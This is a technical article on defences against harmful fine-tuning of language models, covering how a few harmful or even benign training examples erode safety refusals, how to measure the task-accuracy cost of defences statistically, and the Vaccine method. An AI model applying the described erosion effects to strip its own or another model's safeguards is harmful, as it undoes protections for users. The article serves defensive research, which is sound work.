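# What defences against harmful fine-tuning cost in task accuracy

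## Harmful fine-tuning and the three points at which a defence can act

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular job. A company might fine-tune a general chat model to sort support tickets or summarise phone calls. Such a model has usually had safety training, which teaches it, among other things, to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens those refusals. This can happen because the data include a handful of harmful examples, or as a side effect of training on data with nothing harmful in them.

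Researchers have proposed several dozen defences since 2023. Each one changes the training or the weights, which can make the model worse at the user's task. The size of this loss depends heavily on the setting and the test, and most researchers use roughly the same setting and kind of test.

### Two rounds of training

The usual setting is fine-tuning as a service, in which a provider such as OpenAI keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers upload training data. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. First, in the alignment stage, the provider trains a raw model on safety data (harmful prompts paired with safe answers) or uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. This happens once. Then each customer uploads a dataset, the provider fine-tunes the aligned model on it, and the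 customer uses the result through the provider's interface.

Providers do not normally repeat the safety training after the second step because, according to the survey, rerunning the whole alignment dataset for every request would cost too much. The survey's other reason is that safety training at that point might damage the task performance the customer wants, so accuracy was already a concern before anyone had designed a defence.

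The threat model assumes that users choose the fine-tuning data but don't control the training algorithm or its settings. The provider controls everything else, so it can filter the uploaded data, alter the training and edit the weights before deployment. It also has safety data and, in many papers, harmful prompts with harmful answers that it can use to design its defence. These examples must differ from the attacker's, because testing a defence against the same data used to build it would not show that it works against other attacks.

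The harmful ratio, *p*, is the fraction of the uploaded data that is harmful. When *p* = 0, the user's data are clean. A user with *p* above zero may not be an attacker, but may have collected the data carelessly. According to the survey, this is the more common case. The survey also describes a more unusual case, in which a user deliberately poisons a model to frame the provider, which is responsible for what its servers output.

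When someone downloads open weights and trains them at home, no provider can filter the training data or repair the model afterwards, so only a defence already built into the weights could have any effect.

### The first findings, and a dispute about harmless data

Several groups discovered the problem independently in the autumn of 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote the best-known paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama's share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with a hundred.

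Harmless data had a smaller effect, but one that is harder to deal with because the data contains no harmful examples for a filter to remove. One pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and the Llama model from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Both models are long out of date, but later studies have found the same effect. For *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained a base Llama-2-7B themselves so that they knew exactly which safety data it had seen. The model's harmful score was 3.3% before fine-tuning. It was 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, 29.7% after dialogue summaries, and 64.0% after a hundred harmful examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning only on school arithmetic made two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, substantially less safe, though harmful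 data reduced their safety more.

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that clean data did little to break safety training in any of the three tasks they tried, and they explicitly dispute the general form of Qi and colleagues' claim that harmless data do damage. Their sample answers suggest a partial explanation. In one task, every answer is either "positive" or "negative". A model with no safety training, fine-tuned on that task alone, answered a question about making counterfeit money with the single word "counterfeit". The classifier correctly marked this as harmless, but the model had stopped answering in sentences without learning to refuse. Its harmful score fell from 72.6 to 34.0. The effect of clean data therefore depends on the data and the model, and a low harmful score can have causes other than safety.

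### What the training does to the weights

Nearly all of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning. The dataset is a list of prompts $x_i$ with target answers $y_i$, and training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the target answers more probable:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta)$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to predict the next token of each target answer. After every small batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

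This sum includes refusals only if someone puts them in the data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines benign fine-tuning as training on a dataset with no harmful content and no demonstrations of refusal. Any weight change that improves prediction of the targets therefore lowers the loss, whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests. Harmful examples are worse because they directly train the model to comply with such requests.

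Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so most of the defence papers train a LoRA adapter instead (the name is short for low-rank adaptation). Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is a small number that the experimenter picks. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the safety-trained model. With $r$ = 8, a common choice, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million frozen weights and 65,536 trainable weights, about 0.4% of the number of frozen ones.

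A small update can still do a lot of harm, as shown by the arithmetic result in *RefusalGuard*, which came from LoRA training. But LoRA does help a defender keep track of what the user's data changed. In the Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues train one adapter for safety, merge it into $W$, and then train a second adapter on the user's data. All the changes from the user's data are then in a separate product $BA$, which the provider can inspect or modify.

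### The standard experiment

The Vaccine paper is a good example of how researchers test a defence. It first trains a raw Llama-2-7B on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers to harmful prompts. It then fine-tunes the model as a user would, by default on 1,000 examples with *p* = 0.1, so 900 come from an ordinary task and 100 are unsafe answers from BeaverTails. After fine-tuning, the model answers 500 harmful prompts it has not seen and, for most tasks, 500 held-out task questions.

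A few ordinary tasks recur across the literature:

- SST-2: label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative.
- AGNews: assign a news article to one of four topics.
- GSM8K: solve a school word problem in arithmetic. Only the final number counts.
- Dialogue summaries, often from a dataset called SAMSum: the score measures word overlap with a human summary.
- AlpacaEval: answer open-ended instructions after training on GPT-4's answers. In the Vaccine paper the score is how often ChatGPT prefers the result to that of an older OpenAI model.

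Papers often call all of these scores "fine-tune accuracy", but a lost point is a larger share of the score on GSM8K, where plain fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B gets over 20% right, than on SST-2, where it gets about 95%.

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe. The usual classifier comes from the makers of BeaverTails. In the survey's measurements, it passes 7.71% of harmful items as harmless and flags 3.64% of harmless ones. Other researchers have GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5, as Qi and colleagues did, or report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, computes the attack success rate by looking for refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. This rule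 counts the one-word answer "counterfeit" as a successful attack, although the classifier labels it harmless.

Starting points also differ. The safety-trained model in the Vaccine paper has a harmful score of 48.6 after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, while Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had much more extensive safety training from Meta, began near zero on Qi and colleagues' measure. A harmful score of 40 may therefore be a good result in one paper and a very bad one in another.

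In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also found surprisingly large swings in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The choice of test data is barely standardised either. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 recent defences and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence shared.

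### A poisoned model looks normal to its user

Task accuracy gives users almost no sign that their data contained harmful examples. In the Vaccine experiments with plain fine-tuning, raising *p* from 0 to 0.2 increased the harmful score from 48.6 to 60.0. SST-2 accuracy was 94.2% at both ends and stayed between 94.2% and 94.8% throughout.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, a later paper from the same group, repeated the exercise with 5,000 training examples:

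| Harmful ratio *p* | Harmful score | SST-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 95.3 |
| 0.05 | 49.1 | 95.3 |
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 95.0 |
| 0.2 | 52.5 | 95.8 |
| 0.3 | 53.6 | 95.3 |

The first 5% of harmful data causes most of the damage. In another experiment in the same paper, accuracy was still 93.8% at *p* = 0.8 and fell to 16.9% only when the dataset contained no SST-2 examples.

Even when four-fifths of the 5,000 examples are harmful, 1,000 real SST-2 examples remain, which is enough for the model to learn the task. It reached 95.1% accuracy with a dataset of only 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. SST-2 is an easy task. On GSM8K, where more examples probably help, replacing most of the data might well lower accuracy noticeably. But I would expect little visible change on GSM8K at the low harmful ratios that a careless user or a cautious attacker would produce, so a user who tests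 only task accuracy would have no warning.

For the same reason, good task accuracy under a defence is not evidence that the defence worked, so the provider has to measure safety separately, with harmful prompts.

### Before, during and after

The survey sorts defences by when they act, and Hossain and colleagues use the same three stages. (The survey also has a small group that acts earlier still, by filtering harmful text out of the pre-training data.)

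| Stage | When the provider pays | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Once, during the alignment stage | Safety data; for many methods also harmful prompts with harmful answers |
| During fine-tuning | At every request | The user's data and, depending on the method, safety data, the safety-trained weights or a classifier |
| After fine-tuning | For every model it repairs | The fine-tuned weights, plus other weights or example data that help locate the damage |

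Defences applied before fine-tuning are meant to produce a model whose refusals later training cannot easily change. The Vaccine paper's main argument for them is that the extra computation is small when spread over all customers. However, the provider must apply the defence before it knows the user's task, the amount of data or the length of training, and the survey cites later work in which early defences proved sensitive to such settings. If the defence makes the model learn more slowly, it affects every customer, including those with clean data.

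During fine-tuning, the provider has the user's data. It can penalise the model for moving far from its safety-trained state, mix safety data into the training, use different system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) in training and deployment, or filter the upload. Mixing gets more expensive as uploads grow, because larger uploads need more safety data. Filtering with the BeaverTails classifier would remove 3.64% of a user's harmless examples and miss 7.71% of the harmful ones, and it offers no protection when clean data causes the damage.

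Post-hoc repair changes the model's weights after the user's training is over. It makes few assumptions about what went wrong, so in principle it can be used whether the training data was harmful or harmless, and a provider could test each model first and repair only those that fail. But the weights it edits also hold what the model learned from the user, so the repair may change task accuracy, which has to be measured again afterwards.

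## How to measure the task accuracy a defence costs

Papers on defences often report the accuracy lost as a single difference, such as half a point on SST-2. To judge that number, a reader needs to find out which run the defended model was compared with, compute how much of the user's improvement from fine-tuning remained, and check whether the test had enough questions to detect a difference of that size.

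### Choosing the reference run

For a provider choosing a defence, the right reference is usually plain fine-tuning, which starts from the same safety-trained model and uses the same user data, including the harmful examples, but no defence. When the defence acts during the alignment stage, the reference model gets ordinary safety training instead, followed by the same fine-tuning.

Another reference can change the sign of the result. Huang and colleagues tested Lisa, which alternates between safety data and user data during fine-tuning, on several models. These are their GSM8K scores for Mistral-7B, with 10% harmful data:

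| Run | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No safety training, then fine-tuning | 34.6 |
| Safety training, then plain fine-tuning | 24.3 |
| Safety training, then fine-tuning with Lisa | 28.0 |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, Lisa gains 3.7 points. Compared with the model that never had safety training, it loses 6.6.

The gain of 3.7 points is the effect of adding Lisa to a service that already includes safety training. The loss of 6.6 points is the combined effect of safety training and Lisa. Safety training alone lowers accuracy by 10.3 points, and adding Lisa recovers about a third of that. The safety training was heavy (30 passes over 10,000 examples), which may be why it lowered Mistral's arithmetic accuracy so much. Llama-2-7B lost only 1.9 points to it, falling from 24.0% to 22.1%. Adding Lisa lowered its accuracy further to 17.9%, which is a loss whether the reference is the model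 with safety training (4.2 points) or without it (6.1 points).

A defence can therefore appear to preserve task accuracy, or even improve it, while the safe model is still well below the accuracy the user could have had. This hardly affects the provider's choice, since the provider won't skip safety training anyway, but it matters a lot for any claim that safety and task learning are compatible.

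### Accuracy cost and share of gain kept

Let $A_0$ be the safety-trained model's score on the user's task before fine-tuning, $A_{\text{plain}}$ its score after plain fine-tuning, and $A_{\text{def}}$ its score after fine-tuning with the defence. Then

$$\text{accuracy cost} = A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{def}}$$

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{A_{\text{def}} - A_0}{A_{\text{plain}} - A_0}$$

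Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model to sort claims. The model sorts 40% correctly before training, 70% after plain fine-tuning and 64% after fine-tuning with a defence. The defence lowers accuracy by 6 points, and the share of the gain kept is 24/30, or 80%. A second customer's model starts at 66% and also ends at 70% without the defence and 64% with it. The defence again lowers accuracy by 6 points, but the share of the gain kept is −2/4, or −50%, because the model is less accurate than it was before fine-tuning.

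Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, give enough scores to compute both measures on a recent model, Qwen-3.5-4B, with data that was half harmful. One of the defences they ran comes from *AsFT* (2025) and penalises weight changes that point away from a direction associated with safety:

| Task | Before fine-tuning (%) | Plain (%) | With AsFT (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Share of gain kept |
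|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 2.1 | 36% |
| AG News | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.7 | −1.7 | undefined |
| GSM8K | 17.0 | 63.3 | 13.8 | 49.5 | −7% |

With the defence, fine-tuning did not improve accuracy on GSM8K, the one task where it otherwise brought a large improvement. The first two rows alone would suggest that the defence has little effect on task accuracy.

The share of gain kept is useful only when plain fine-tuning produces a clear gain. On AG News it added nothing, so the share is undefined. On SST-2 it added 3.3 points, or fewer than seven of the 200 test questions, so the 36% share kept there is close to meaningless.

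A report should also say which model it measures the gain from. The same Qwen model scored 28.0% on GSM8K before Entesari and Fazlyab gave it their own safety training, and 17.0% afterwards. Their method reached 26.7%. Measured from 17.0%, it keeps 21% of the gain, but a customer who had been using the original model would see a small loss. On AG News, the original model scored 100%, which no fine-tuned version matched. The scoring rule probably helped, because it accepts any answer that contains the right label.

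### How many test questions it takes

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and a different set of questions would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a model that gets a fraction $a$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 500 questions (the size of most of the Vaccine tests) and 94% accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$, here about 1.5 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.9 points. If a paper reports 94% for plain fine-tuning and 93% for its defence, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about four points to a gain of about two.

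In the Lisa experiments, Huang and colleagues measured GSM8K accuracy on 1,000 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, Lisa's 3.7-point gain over plain fine-tuning has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the gain is borderline. The 6.6-point loss against the model without safety training exceeds its margin of error of about 4.1 points. Their AlpacaEval test had only 122 questions, so differences of up to about 12 points could be chance.

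A researcher planning a test should work in the other direction and ask how many questions would reliably reveal a loss of a given size. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the loss is real, the test will find it statistically significant four times out of five. The number of questions is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the loss to detect and $V$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a fall from 94% to 93%, $\delta$ is 0.01. If each model answers its own separate questions, the two variances add up:

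$$V = 0.94 \times 0.06 + 0.93 \times 0.07 = 0.1215$$

This gives about 9,500 questions per model. None of the standard experiments comes near that.

### Giving both models the same questions

The number falls sharply when both models answer the same questions and the analysis compares them question by question. Most questions then drop out, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. Let $b$ be the fraction that only the plain model gets right and $c$ the fraction that only the defended model gets right. The accuracy cost is $b - c$, and

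$$V = b + c - (b - c)^2$$

If $b$ is 2% and $c$ is 1%, the defence still lowers accuracy by one percentage point, but $V$ is only 0.0299, so the test needs about 2,350 questions.

That example assumes that the models disagree on just 3% of questions, which a researcher won't know in advance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that, on most tests, $V$ for a paired comparison is close to $a(1-a)$, the variance of one model alone.

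| Comparison, 94% against 93% | *V* | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each model | 0.1215 | about 9,500 per model |
| Same questions, Wang's rule of thumb | 0.0564 | about 4,400 |
| Same questions, disagreement on 3% | 0.0299 | about 2,350 |

Some tasks don't have even this many test examples. The official SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated that it could reliably detect differences between strong models only down to about one point. The Lisa experiments used only 872 sentences.

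When the individual answers are available, McNemar's test is the usual check for whether a difference in accuracy is significant. It uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that out of 500 questions the plain model alone gets 12 right and the defended model alone gets 7, a drop in accuracy of one percentage point. The test statistic is $(12-7)^2/(12+7)$, or 1.3, well below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that makes such comparisons from a table of results for each question.

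Many papers publish only the totals. Their readers can still use Wang's rule, which implies that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one score. For 500 questions at 94%, the 95% margin on the difference is about 2.1 points, compared with 2.9 if the two scores are treated as independent.

A non-significant difference is weak evidence that a defence doesn't reduce accuracy, since almost any loss is non-significant on a small test. To support that claim, the researcher should decide beforehand what loss would be negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its limits in advance when testing whether a model's behaviour has changed. If a provider will tolerate a loss of one percentage point and accuracy is 94%, 500 questions are too few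 to show that the loss is within the limit, even if the two models score the same. Wang's rule gives about 2,200.

### Repeating the training

Testing on more questions gives a better estimate of how accurate two particular models are. But a defence is a training method, and the same method produces a different model each time the random seed changes. The seed sets the order of the examples and the initial values in the LoRA adapter, among other things.

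The choice of training seed can matter more than the choice of questions. In Entesari and Fazlyab's GSM8K results for Qwen-3.5-4B, the standard deviation across three seeds was 6.4 points for plain fine-tuning and 17.2 for Vaccine, while the sampling error from 200 questions is only about 3.4 points. In the same results, SafeGrad, a defence that changes training updates when they conflict with safety, averaged 54.2% against 63.3% for plain fine-tuning. With three runs each, the 95% margin of error on this apparent 9.1-point loss is about 17 points.

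A single run doesn't show how much results vary between runs. In the Lisa paper, two tables report accuracies of 17.9% and 14.3% for what appears to be the same default set-up, Llama-2-7B trained on GSM8K. Plain fine-tuning scored 22.1%, so Lisa lowered accuracy by either 4.2 or 7.8 points. Safety scores vary too. Fraser and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on the same data with five seeds, and in the worst case the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of one defence with identical settings scored 72 and 81 on a measure of resilience to harmful training, a gap about as large as several of the gaps between methods.

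Running more seeds doesn't replace a large test set, though. Wang points out that if every run answers the same questions, the spread between runs leaves out the error due to the choice of questions. Two runs can also have nearly equal accuracy but get different questions right, which is why *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measures agreement on individual items separately from variance in the overall score.

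One precaution that takes little extra compute is to train the undefended model twice with different seeds and compare the two runs exactly as if one of them had a defence. Any difference in accuracy between them is noise, so a defence's measured accuracy loss is credible only if it is clearly larger.

### Tuning the reference as carefully as the defence

A badly tuned reference run makes a defence appear to reduce task accuracy less than it does. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The Lisa experiments used the same fine-tuning rate for all methods, which can make the comparison unfair because different methods can need different rates.

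In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues found that this mistake had distorted research on improved versions of LoRA. Of 64 papers they checked, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine supposed improvements separately on mathematics, coding and other tasks. The methods' best scores were within 1–2% of each other, although the best learning rates sometimes differed by a factor of ten. These methods aren't defences, but many defences also change the size or direction of weight updates, so there is little reason to expect one learning rate to suit them all.

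The error from a poorly tuned reference run can easily be as large as the accuracy losses that defence papers report. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports results for a model trained to recognise unsafe prompts. With LoRA, the learning rate chosen in advance gave an accuracy 3.4 points below that of the best rate found later. With full fine-tuning, the gap was only 0.2 points. If a LoRA reference run were 3.4 points short of its best, a well-tuned defence that lowered accuracy by three points would appear to cause no loss.

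The defence and the reference should get the same number of tuning attempts, scored on validation data that is separate from the final test. The learning rate also affects safety, so tuning for accuracy alone can make the model less safe. In the AsFT experiments, two rival defences kept harmful scores low only within a narrow range of learning rates. Evaluations should report each accuracy figure with the harmful score from the same run.

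Another useful baseline is plain fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer steps, because training less usually preserves more of the original model, including its refusals. If this baseline matches the defended model on both accuracy and harmful score, the defence has achieved nothing that the provider couldn't get by training less.

### Trainability, general ability and over-refusal

Many papers cite scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects) or MT-Bench (in which a judge model rates answers in short conversations) as evidence that a defence reduces task accuracy only slightly. These benchmarks test general ability, so they can reveal that a defence has damaged the model, but a model may keep all its general knowledge and still fail to learn the customer's task.

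Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, make this distinction in a set of conditions for a successful defence. They mainly have in mind defences built into a model before release, when the defender can't control later training:

- Resistance: harmful training never pushes the model past a chosen level of harmfulness (strong resistance), or does so only after more steps than the attacker can afford (weak resistance).
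- Stability: the defended model is about as good at harmless tasks as the undefended one, before anyone fine-tunes either.
- Generalization: resistance also holds against harmful examples that the defender didn't use.
- Trainability: users can still fine-tune the model on harmless tasks, with similar results in a similar number of steps.

Write $g(M, D)$ for the performance of model $M$ on data $D$, and $M^*$ for the defended model. A subscript gives the number of training steps. In slightly simplified form, stability requires

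$$g(M^*_0, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_0, D_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a general test such as MMLU. Trainability requires

$$g(M^*_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx g(M_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

where $D_{\text{ok}}$ is a harmless task and $\epsilon$ is a small number of steps. Task accuracy after fine-tuning is a measure of trainability. It can miss one thing that the formula includes: a defended model might reach the same accuracy but take three times as long, and a test at the end of a long training run wouldn't show the difference. Recording accuracy at several points during training would.

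Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. They still recommend testing it, partly because an untrainable model gives people with harmless purposes a reason to break the defence. A fine-tuning service needs trainability because its customers pay for it. The later paper *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which aims to make harmful training slow, also lists the model's usefulness for harmless purposes and its trainability as separate goals.

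They advise choosing a task that the model does badly without training, so that fine-tuning brings a large improvement. By this standard, SST-2 is a poor test for recent models, despite its popularity. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, Qwen-3.5-4B scored 91.5% on it with no additional training, and Qwen-3.5-9B scored 99.5%. A defence could block nearly all learning on such a task and lose only a few points.

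Over-refusal also needs its own test. A model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful score, and a defence that pushes a model towards refusing may make it refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The film reviews in SST-2 and the arithmetic problems in GSM8K contain few such requests, so accuracy on either benchmark could stay the same even if the model refused many of them elsewhere.

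## Training with perturbed embeddings before fine-tuning: Vaccine

Vaccine changes only the alignment stage and needs only safety data. While the model learns to refuse harmful requests, training distorts the numbers that pass between its layers. This is meant to help the refusals survive later fine-tuning on a user's data. Huang, Hu and Liu released the method early in 2024 and called it the first defence against harmful fine-tuning.

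In the Vaccine paper's main test, on Llama-2-7B, the defence lowered task accuracy by about one point on average. When the same group tested it on Mistral-7B a few months later, accuracy fell by between 6 and 35 points, depending on the task. These experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date, so the exact figures are now only of historical interest. The difference between the two results still matters when judging claims that a defence barely lowers accuracy.

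### Harmful embedding drift

For every token, each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, to the next layer. Huang and colleagues ran the model on the safety data before and after the user's fine-tuning, recorded the embeddings at the output of each attention layer, and measured the Euclidean distance between the two sets. Both this distance and the model's loss on the safety data grew with the harmful ratio. The researchers named this shift in the embeddings harmful embedding drift.

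Some drift is unavoidable. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to that matrix, the output becomes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

The extra term $\Delta W x$ is the drift. With a LoRA adapter, it equals $BAx$.

The evidence that drift breaks the refusals is correlational. During plain fine-tuning, drift began to rise at around step 1,000, and the loss on the safety data began to rise at around step 1,500. This order is consistent with drift breaking the refusals, but both increases could also result from the model learning to give harmful answers.

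### How the training works

Let $e_l$ be the embedding that layer $l$ produces and $\epsilon_l$ a perturbation added to it. Vaccine looks for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; w, \epsilon)$$

where $(x_i, y_i)$ is a harmful prompt with its safe answer, $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss for predicting that answer, and $\epsilon$ joins the perturbations of all the layers into one long vector. The inner maximum is the worst damage that a perturbation of length $\rho$ or less can do to the safe answers. The outer minimum asks for weights that give the safe answers anyway. The user's future data appear nowhere in the formula, so the perturbation has to stand in for drift that nobody has yet observed.

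Solving the inner problem exactly would be very slow, so Vaccine approximates the loss by a straight line. With $g_l$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $e_l$,

$$\mathcal{L}(w, \epsilon) \approx \mathcal{L}(w, 0) + \sum_l \epsilon_l^\top g_l$$

The sum is the inner product of $\epsilon$ with $g$, the vector that joins all the gradients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it cannot exceed $\rho \|g\|$, and it reaches that value when $\epsilon$ points in the same direction as $g$. The worst perturbation is therefore

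$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho \, \frac{g_l}{\|g\|}$$

All layers share one budget $\rho$, so the layers whose embeddings affect the safe answers most get the largest perturbations.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch of safety data forwards and backwards through the model to obtain every $g_l$.
2. Compute the perturbations $\epsilon_l^*$.
3. Run the same batch again with $\epsilon_l^*$ added to the output of each layer, and compute the gradient of the new loss with respect to the weights.
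4. Update the weights with that gradient.

The second run roughly doubles the training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama-2-7B, and adds about 0.1 GB of memory. Vaccine perturbs the embeddings only during the alignment stage. The user's fine-tuning is ordinary, so a provider can also combine Vaccine with defences that act later.

### Accuracy on Llama-2-7B

The main experiment used 1,000 user examples from SST-2 and replaced different fractions of them with harmful ones. "Plain" means ordinary safety training followed by ordinary fine-tuning.

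| Harmful ratio *p* | Plain accuracy (%) | Vaccine accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Plain harmful score | Vaccine harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 1.6 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| 0.01 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 1.8 | 49.8 | 42.2 |
| 0.05 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 1.8 | 52.6 | 42.8 |
| 0.1 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 0.6 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| 0.2 | 94.2 | 95.0 | −0.8 | 60.0 | 56.6 |
| Average | 94.4 | 93.4 | 1.0 | 53.2 | 46.4 |

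Customers with clean or nearly clean data lose the most accuracy. When the proportion of harmful data, *p*, is 0.2, the accuracy loss disappears, but the safety gain is half or less of what it is at lower proportions. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on harmful data erases the perturbation's effect on the task but weakens alignment.

Vaccine's safety training was weak, leaving the model with a harmful score of 43.8 before fine-tuning on any user data. Up to *p* = 0.05, Vaccine kept the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning, with harmful scores above 40.

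Vaccine also reduced accuracy little or not at all on other tasks. GSM8K accuracy fell from 23.4% to 22.4%, AG News stayed at 89.2%, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 43.1% to 44.2%, a difference of about two questions out of 200. The harmful score fell by 11 points on AG News and almost 14 on AlpacaEval, but only by 3.4 on GSM8K. A model with no safety training reached 27.8% on GSM8K, so ordinary safety training lowered accuracy on that task more than the perturbation did.

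### Is the loss at most 1.8 points?

The paper's introduction describes the loss as negligible, "up to 1.8%". That is the largest loss in the table above, but other experiments in the same paper have larger ones:

| Experiment | Plain accuracy (%) | Vaccine accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, comparison with a faster version of Vaccine | 94.4 | 92.4 | 2.0 |
| SST-2, only 500 user examples | 93.0 | 90.8 | 2.2 |
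| GSM8K, comparison of adapter designs | 23.2 | 20.2 | 3.0 |

Vaccine's loss on GSM8K is 13% of the plain score. Before the user's fine-tuning, the Vaccine model scored 2.2% on GSM8K and 17.6% on SST-2. Measured from those starting scores, Vaccine keeps about 86% of the gain on GSM8K and, at *p* = 0.1, about 99% of the gain on SST-2.

In the adapter comparison, however, Vaccine raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.0 points when a single adapter replaced the usual two, from 18.6% with plain fine-tuning to 21.6%. A provider would presumably choose the better plain set-up, which reached 23.2%, and single-adapter Vaccine is 1.6 points less accurate than that.

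Each of these tests had 500 questions. The 95% margin on the difference between two independent GSM8K scores at this level is about 5 points, so neither the loss of 3.0 nor the gain of 3.0 is distinguishable from chance. The SST-2 losses of 2.0 and 2.2 points are also smaller than their margins of about 3.1 and 3.4 points. However, Vaccine was less accurate than plain fine-tuning in eight of nine combinations of harmful ratio and number of user examples, so a true loss of one or two points on SST-2 is plausible. The paper doesn't establish 1.8 as an upper limit.

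### The strength of the perturbation

The setting that matters most is $\rho$. The paper's text doesn't state its default, but Huang and colleagues use $\rho = 2$ in the example on their code page, and the scores for $\rho = 2$ closely match the main results. They varied it on SST-2 with *p* = 0.1, where plain fine-tuning had an accuracy of 94.4% and a harmful score of 55.2:

| $\rho$ | SST-2 accuracy (%) | Harmful score | Loss on safety data after fine-tuning |
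|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.4 | 54.4 | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 95.0 | 56.8 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 94.4 | 54.4 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 93.6 | 49.0 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 92.8 | 46.2 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 89.0 | 44.2 | 0.0089 |

Up to $\rho = 1$, Vaccine has no clear effect on either accuracy or the harmful score. Above that, both fall, and each point of reduction in the harmful score comes with a larger loss of accuracy as $\rho$ increases. Raising $\rho$ from 5 to 10 lowers the harmful score by 2.0 points and accuracy by 3.8.

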